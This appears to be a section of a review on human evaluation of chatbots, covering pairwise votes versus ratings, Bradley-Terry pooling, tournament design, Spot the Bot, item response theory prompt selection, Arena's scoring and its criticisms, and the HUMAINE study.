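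The closest test of corrected ratings comes from the study of Chinese paintings. Zhao and colleagues turned each expert's scores into choices between paintings, which removed differences in harshness because each choice depended only on the order of one expert's scores. Direct choices still produced slightly higher agreement, so harshness can't explain all of their advantage in that study. Rounding might explain the rest, since two paintings with the same score produce a tie.

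Comparison doesn't remove differences between judges either. Some of the painting experts never called a tie, while one called a tie in 26% of pairs. Experts who called more ties tended to agree less with the group.

Choices between current chatbots can be noisy too. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two paid participants compared each of 175 pairs of dialogues and chose the system they thought would satisfy the user more, or called a tie. They gave the same answer 47% of the time, and 65% of the time when neither called a tie. If all the pairs without ties were equally hard and the two people judged independently, each would have picked the better dialogue about 77% of the time. The study collected no ratings of single dialogues, so it can't show whether a slider would have been more reliable.

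## Tournaments with many systems and public voting

A round robin between k systems has k(k − 1)/2 matchups. The 2019 tournament had 28 matchups between eight chatbots, and a tournament with 20 chatbots would have 190. Rating 20 chatbots takes only 20 sets of ratings. Adding a 21st chatbot would require 20 more matchups in a round robin, but only one more set of ratings.

Smith and colleagues count this growth against pairwise comparison, but the objection only holds if researchers judge each matchup by its own votes alone.

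### Pooling votes with a Bradley-Terry model

A Bradley-Terry model also uses the votes from other matchups. It gives each system a strength, θ, and predicts that system i beats system j with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Under this rule, the odds of winning multiply across pairs. Suppose Ash beats Birch in 60 of 100 votes, or odds of 1.5 to 1, and Birch beats Cedar in 70 of 100, or about 2.33 to 1. The model then gives Ash odds of 3.5 to 1 of beating Cedar, a win rate of 78%, although nobody has compared the two.

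The prediction is less certain than a direct result. Its 95% range is about 66% to 86%, and the 200 votes provide as much information about Ash and Cedar as 65 direct votes would. If 100 people then compare Ash with Cedar and Ash wins 70 times, the model's estimate for that matchup becomes about 73%.

In a round robin between k closely matched systems, pooling votes across matchups gives the same precision as multiplying the votes on every matchup by k/2. The table shows roughly how many total judgments a study needs for 80% power to detect a 60% win rate between any two systems. These estimates are based on the earlier assumption that a choice is as noisy as the difference between two ratings, and they do not include a correction for multiple tests.

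| Systems | Matchups | Votes, each matchup tested alone | Votes, pooled | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 196 | 196 | 245 |
| 8 | 28 | 5,500 | 1,400 | 980 |
| 20 | 190 | 37,200 | 3,700 | 2,400 |

With pooling, the number of votes grows roughly in proportion to the number of systems, as does the number of ratings. Ratings still have the advantage in large tournaments, and each rating requires reading only one dialogue.

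Pooling helps less when the systems differ widely. If one system beats another 95% of the time, each vote between them gives only about a fifth as much information about the difference in their strength as a vote between two equally strong systems. Organisers therefore need fewer votes when they pair systems of similar strength.

The model also assumes that one strength per system predicts every result, and real results sometimes contradict this. Sedoc and Ungar (2020), in *Item Response Theory for Efficient Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, found that the chatbot Cakechat was significantly better than a simpler chatbot also trained on Twitter. A third chatbot, trained on film subtitles, was almost significantly better than Cakechat. It should have beaten the simpler chatbot easily, but the two were about equal. Given the published margins of error, a contradiction this large would arise by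 chance about 3% of the time. Several groups of three chatbots could have produced one, so this one may still be due to chance. Sedoc and Ungar suggest that the replies of two chatbots trained on Twitter are easier to compare directly.

### Which matchups to hold

Researchers who can't hold every matchup have to choose which ones to hold. In their 2015 paper, Shah and colleagues worked out how the choice affects the error in the estimated strengths. If n votes are spread evenly over the chosen matchups, the total squared error in the worst case is proportional to

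- k²/n if every system meets every other
- k²/n if every system meets one common opponent
- at least k³/n in a chain, where the first system meets the second, the second meets the third, and so on.

No pattern of matchups can improve on k²/n by more than a constant factor. A chain of matchups does badly because comparing the systems at its two ends means adding up the errors of every link. Two groups of systems connected by only one matchup do equally badly, as would happen if two laboratories ran their own tournaments and shared a single matchup.

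The constant factor can still matter to a budget. For 20 closely matched systems, comparing one of them with each of the others takes about 1.9 times as many votes as comparing every pair to reach the same average precision. Comparing the systems in a chain, each with the next, takes seven times as many. The common opponent in the first design should also be about as good as the others, because if they all beat it 95% of the time, the votes do little to distinguish them.

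A sparser tournament, where each system meets only a few others but no group is nearly cut off from the rest, also achieves k²/n. Shah and colleagues recommend it for small samples, since a full round robin of 20 systems takes 190 votes to compare each pair just once.

They tested five patterns on Mechanical Turk with three of their tasks (circles, ages and distances), randomly assigning 140 workers in each. Comparing all pairs gave the smallest errors and the chain gave the largest, as the theory predicts.

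### Spot the Bot

In *Spot The Bot*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2020) cut costs by having chatbots talk to each other, so that each conversation tests two systems without a human participant. They mix these conversations with ones between humans. A crowdworker reads the first few exchanges and labels each speaker as human or bot, or answers "unsure".

A win function uses the labels to decide which chatbot wins. "Human" beats "unsure", and "unsure" beats "bot". If a worker labels Ash human and Birch unsure, Ash wins, and if both get the same label, neither wins. Ash's win rate is its wins divided by the sum of its wins and losses. TrueSkill, an algorithm developed to rate video-game players, turns the win rates into a ranking. A bootstrap test then redraws the results at random many times and ranks the chatbots each time. Chatbots that the test can't reliably separate share a place.

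The method combines rating with pairwise comparison. Workers judge whether each speaker is human, and Deriu and colleagues then compare the chatbots using those judgments. They can also calculate an absolute measure, the share of workers who still haven't identified a chatbot as a bot after two, three or five exchanges.

On PersonaChat, BlenderBot came first and Lost in Conversation second. Key-Value beat Hugging Face 77% of the time, although Hugging Face had ranked higher in the ConvAI2 competition. Key-Value had also beaten Hugging Face in the 2019 self-chats, 74% of the time. Hugging Face's chatbot had no human partner in either evaluation, so conversations between two bots may share the main weakness of self-chats.

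Deriu and colleagues tested how many conversations a stable ranking needs by repeatedly drawing random subsets of the 45 they had for each pair of systems. On one task, 33 conversations per pair gave the same ranking in at least 95% of draws, while the other two tasks needed more than 40. For PersonaChat, removing either Key-Value or Lost in Conversation, two systems that performed almost equally well, lowered the number to 25. If no conversation could appear twice in the same subset, these figures are too low, because any subset of 40 contains nearly all 45 conversations.

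Deriu and colleagues' estimate of working time also looks too low. They allow 16 minutes per pairing, for 40 annotations of 24 seconds each, or less than three hours for five chatbots. But the stability test counted conversations, not annotations, and six workers judged each conversation, two at each length. Forty conversations therefore take about 96 minutes per pairing, or 16 hours for five chatbots. That is still about half the 33 hours needed to hold 100 four-minute chats with each of the five. The paper gives a figure ten times higher for the chats, apparently by mistake. With ten or more chatbots, the chats would take less time than the pairwise judgments, whereas Deriu and colleagues put the crossover at 51.

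### Choosing prompts that separate chatbots

Sedoc and Ungar tried to need fewer votes by choosing better prompts. Three workers each saw a prompt with replies from two chatbots and picked the better reply or called a tie. The prompt's net score ranged from −3, if all three preferred the first chatbot, to 3, if all three preferred the second.

They analysed the scores with item response theory, which examiners use to measure students and exam questions at the same time. Here the "student" is a pair of chatbots, and its "ability", θ, is how much better the second chatbot is than the first. The probability that the net score on prompt j is at least c is

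1 / (1 + e^−αⱼ(θ − bⱼ꜀))

where bⱼ꜀ is the difficulty of reaching that score and αⱼ is the prompt's discrimination, or how sharply it separates good chatbots from bad ones. "My name is david. what is my name?" separates weak chatbots, while two strong ones will both get it right. A prompt such as "what is the purpose of being intelligent?" may separate the strong ones.

Sedoc and Ungar worked with 20 comparisons between chatbots, all on the same 200 prompts. They used 19 of the comparisons to pick the most discriminating prompts and tested the choice on the remaining one. The best 100 prompts gave the same precision as all 200, while 100 random prompts gave clearly less. On another set, they cut 1,000 prompts to 150 with negligible loss. Choosing separate prompts for the stronger and weaker chatbots helped further.

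The method already took little time and money. Three votes on each of 200 prompts take about an hour of work and cost $7.20, according to the *Appendix for Item Response Theory for Human Efficient Evaluation of Chatbots* (2020), so halving the prompts saves about half an hour. But researchers first need votes on many chatbots to learn which prompts distinguish between them, so they save time only if they run repeated evaluations. The workers also judged only single replies, and the benefit may not carry over to stronger chatbots, since Lee gained almost nothing from a similar approach in newer data.

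### How Arena turns votes into scores

Public voting avoids most of these costs because the judges are unpaid. The largest system began as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and opened in April 2023, according to the encyclopedia article *Arena (AI platform)*. It moved to its own site in September 2024 to become more independent, according to LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024). It became known as LMArena and has been called Arena since January 2026. By Arena's own count in June 2026, it had more than 10 million monthly users, who had cast over 82 million votes.

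A visitor types a prompt, reads the replies of two anonymous models, and votes for one or calls a tie. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, describe how the votes become scores:

1. A program finds the Bradley-Terry strengths that make the actual votes most probable. A tie counts as half a win for each side.
2. It multiplies the strengths by 400 and adds a constant, chosen so that one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, always scores 1,114.
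3. A bootstrap redraws the votes many times and recalculates the scores, which gives each score a confidence interval.
4. A second ranking uses the ends of the intervals, so models that the votes can't separate may share a place.

As in chess ratings, a lead of 400 points on Arena means the higher-rated system has odds of ten to one of winning. A lead of 100 points corresponds to a win rate of 64%, and a lead of 10 points to 51.4%. Detecting a 10-point lead with 80% power would take about 9,500 votes between the two systems. Few researchers could pay for that many votes, but Arena can collect them. However, more votes can't correct a bias that all the voters share, and most of the criticism of Arena concerns bias.

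### Criticisms of public voting

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) makes the best-known criticism of these tournaments. As Huang and colleagues summarise it, large developers could test several versions of a model privately and report only the best one. Reporting only the highest score inflates results even if nobody cheats. If a developer tests ten equally good versions, and each score has a standard error of 5 points, the highest-scoring one will on average appear almost 8 points better than it is.

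In a post introducing itself, LMArena defended testing before release, calling it a positive thing if testing helps models suit "millions of people's preferences". That may be true, but it doesn't address selective reporting. New votes on the chosen version after its release would remove the resulting score inflation, as long as the published score left out the earlier votes.

A related problem arose in April 2025, when Meta's Llama 4 Maverick beat GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on the leaderboard with a different version from the one Meta had released to the public. LMArena changed its policies in response.

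Voters may reward a reply for being long, confident or neatly formatted. Petrova and colleagues cite earlier research in which people gave too little weight to factual errors and favoured assertive answers. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, setting a minimum reply length produced a far larger lead in side-by-side votes than in ratings, and Arena's voters also see replies side by side.

LMArena's answer is "style control", which tries to separate the effects of tone and formatting from the rest of a preference. The usual way to do this is to add a term for style to the Bradley-Terry model. For length, the model becomes

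log-odds of winning = θᵢ − θⱼ + β × (difference in length)

If voters prefer longer replies whichever model wrote them, β captures that preference and the models' estimated strengths no longer include it. But if a model writes longer replies because it explains more, the correction may remove part of a real advantage.

Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which chatbot ranked first. In a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two was enough. One version of GPT-4 had lost to two models ranked 43rd and 45th, and without those losses it rose from second place to first. Upsets like these have the most influence because the ranking model assigns them such low probabilities.

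| Dataset | Votes or games removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

This result is less serious than it sounds, because Huang and colleagues picked the votes for their effect, and removing two random votes would almost never matter. In 1,000 votes between two equal models, chance typically moves each side's total by about 16, so a lead that depends on two votes is effectively a tie and shouldn't be read as a real difference. Confidence intervals should prevent that misreading, but Huang and colleagues also found cases where a model was the only leader even after accounting for the intervals, and removing a small share of the votes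 ended its sole lead.

"Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings" suggests that MT-Bench's rankings are more robust than Chatbot Arena's because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. But it also reports that robustness depends on the gap in scores between models, so the reason may instead be that MT-Bench's leader was further ahead. Among other things, the paper recommends asking voters how confident they are, which would recover some information about the strength of each preference.

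**Rigged and careless votes.** Huang and colleagues also review work on deliberate manipulation. In one study, planting a few hundred votes among 1.7 million significantly changed the top of the rankings. Attackers can work out which model wrote an anonymous reply and vote for or against it. Proposed defences include requiring voters to log in, limiting how fast they can vote and detecting suspicious patterns. Another study replaced 10% of votes with random ones, which moved two models by up to five places.

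In September 2025, LMArena began selling evaluations to AI developers and other companies. Constantin reported that by June 2026 this business was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. The company therefore earns money from some of the companies it ranks, which is a conflict of interest but not evidence that payment has affected any score.

### Choosing the voters: HUMAINE

Arena's voters are self-selected, and nobody knows how well they represent other users. Petrova and colleagues designed their study, HUMAINE, to fix this. They drew their 23,404 participants from 22 groups in the United States and Britain, defined by age, ethnicity and politics, and weighted the results to match census data.

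Each participant chose a topic and sent messages to two anonymous models at once. After at least three turns, they picked the better model or a tie on five questions, four about particular qualities and one about the overall winner. The task took about 15 minutes and paid £9 an hour. The 119,890 judgments amount to about 24,000 comparisons, 6,000 person-hours and £54,000 in pay. With 28 models, that is an average of 63 comparisons per pairing. Ranking the models from so few votes per pairing requires pooling.

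Petrova and colleagues extended the Bradley-Terry model in two ways. It estimates how often people call ties on each question, and it lets each model's strength vary by age, ethnicity and political group. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28. Many models lower down were statistically indistinguishable. (The paper contradicts itself on communication style, naming Gemini as the leader in one place and DeepSeek's V3 in another.)

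Participants called a tie 10% of the time on the overall winner but 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety. If researchers drop ties, detecting a 60% win rate takes about 218 comparisons on the first question and 560 on the second. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have been about equally safe, or that ordinary conversations rarely test safety, and they recommend conversations designed to raise safety issues. The most common topics included health, sport and cooking, and few such chats would reveal whether a model helps with something dangerous.

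Models' ranks varied more with age than with politics or ethnicity. On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups. The larger shifts by age are probably real. Chance inevitably moves some ranks when so many models are nearly level, but it should affect ethnic and political groups at least as much, since they are smaller on average. Older people also called a tie on the overall winner more often (12.5% against 9.7%).

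These differences mean that the mix of voters can change a ranking. The same may be true of Arena, since *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) found substantial differences between groups of voters in LMArena's data. HUMAINE is limited to two countries and short conversations, and its participants do paid online tasks and may differ from other people of the same age and politics.

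### What a ranking cannot show

A ranking, like a single win rate, doesn't show whether any system is good enough. Suppose Ash, Birch and Cedar all give wrong advice about drug doses in one conversation out of ten. A tournament would still produce a winner, perhaps the one with the friendliest tone, and a clinic that relied on the ranking wouldn't learn about the errors. Similarly, the 65% tie rate on trust, ethics and safety doesn't show whether participants found both models safe or both unsafe.

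Pairwise votes don't show how well either model did in absolute terms, so a separate measure is needed. Petrova and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score every conversation from 1 to 5 on whether the user achieved their goal, and 92.6% of conversations scored 4 or 5. At least by GPT-4.1's scores, that suggests people were mostly choosing between models that worked.

A ranking also doesn't show whether all the systems have improved. The Bradley-Terry model predicts results only from the differences between systems' strengths, so if every system improved by the same amount, every win rate would stay the same. This is also why Arena has to fix one model's score, which it sets at 1,114.

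Keeping an old model in the tournament, unchanged, gives newer models a baseline to improve on. But once new models beat it almost every time, researchers learn little from those matchups and have to compare old and new models indirectly, through models released in between. The errors in these comparisons add up. With Likert ratings, researchers would still need to collect new ratings of the old chatbots, because people's standards change and a chatbot that earned 4 out of 5 in 2019 might earn 2 today.
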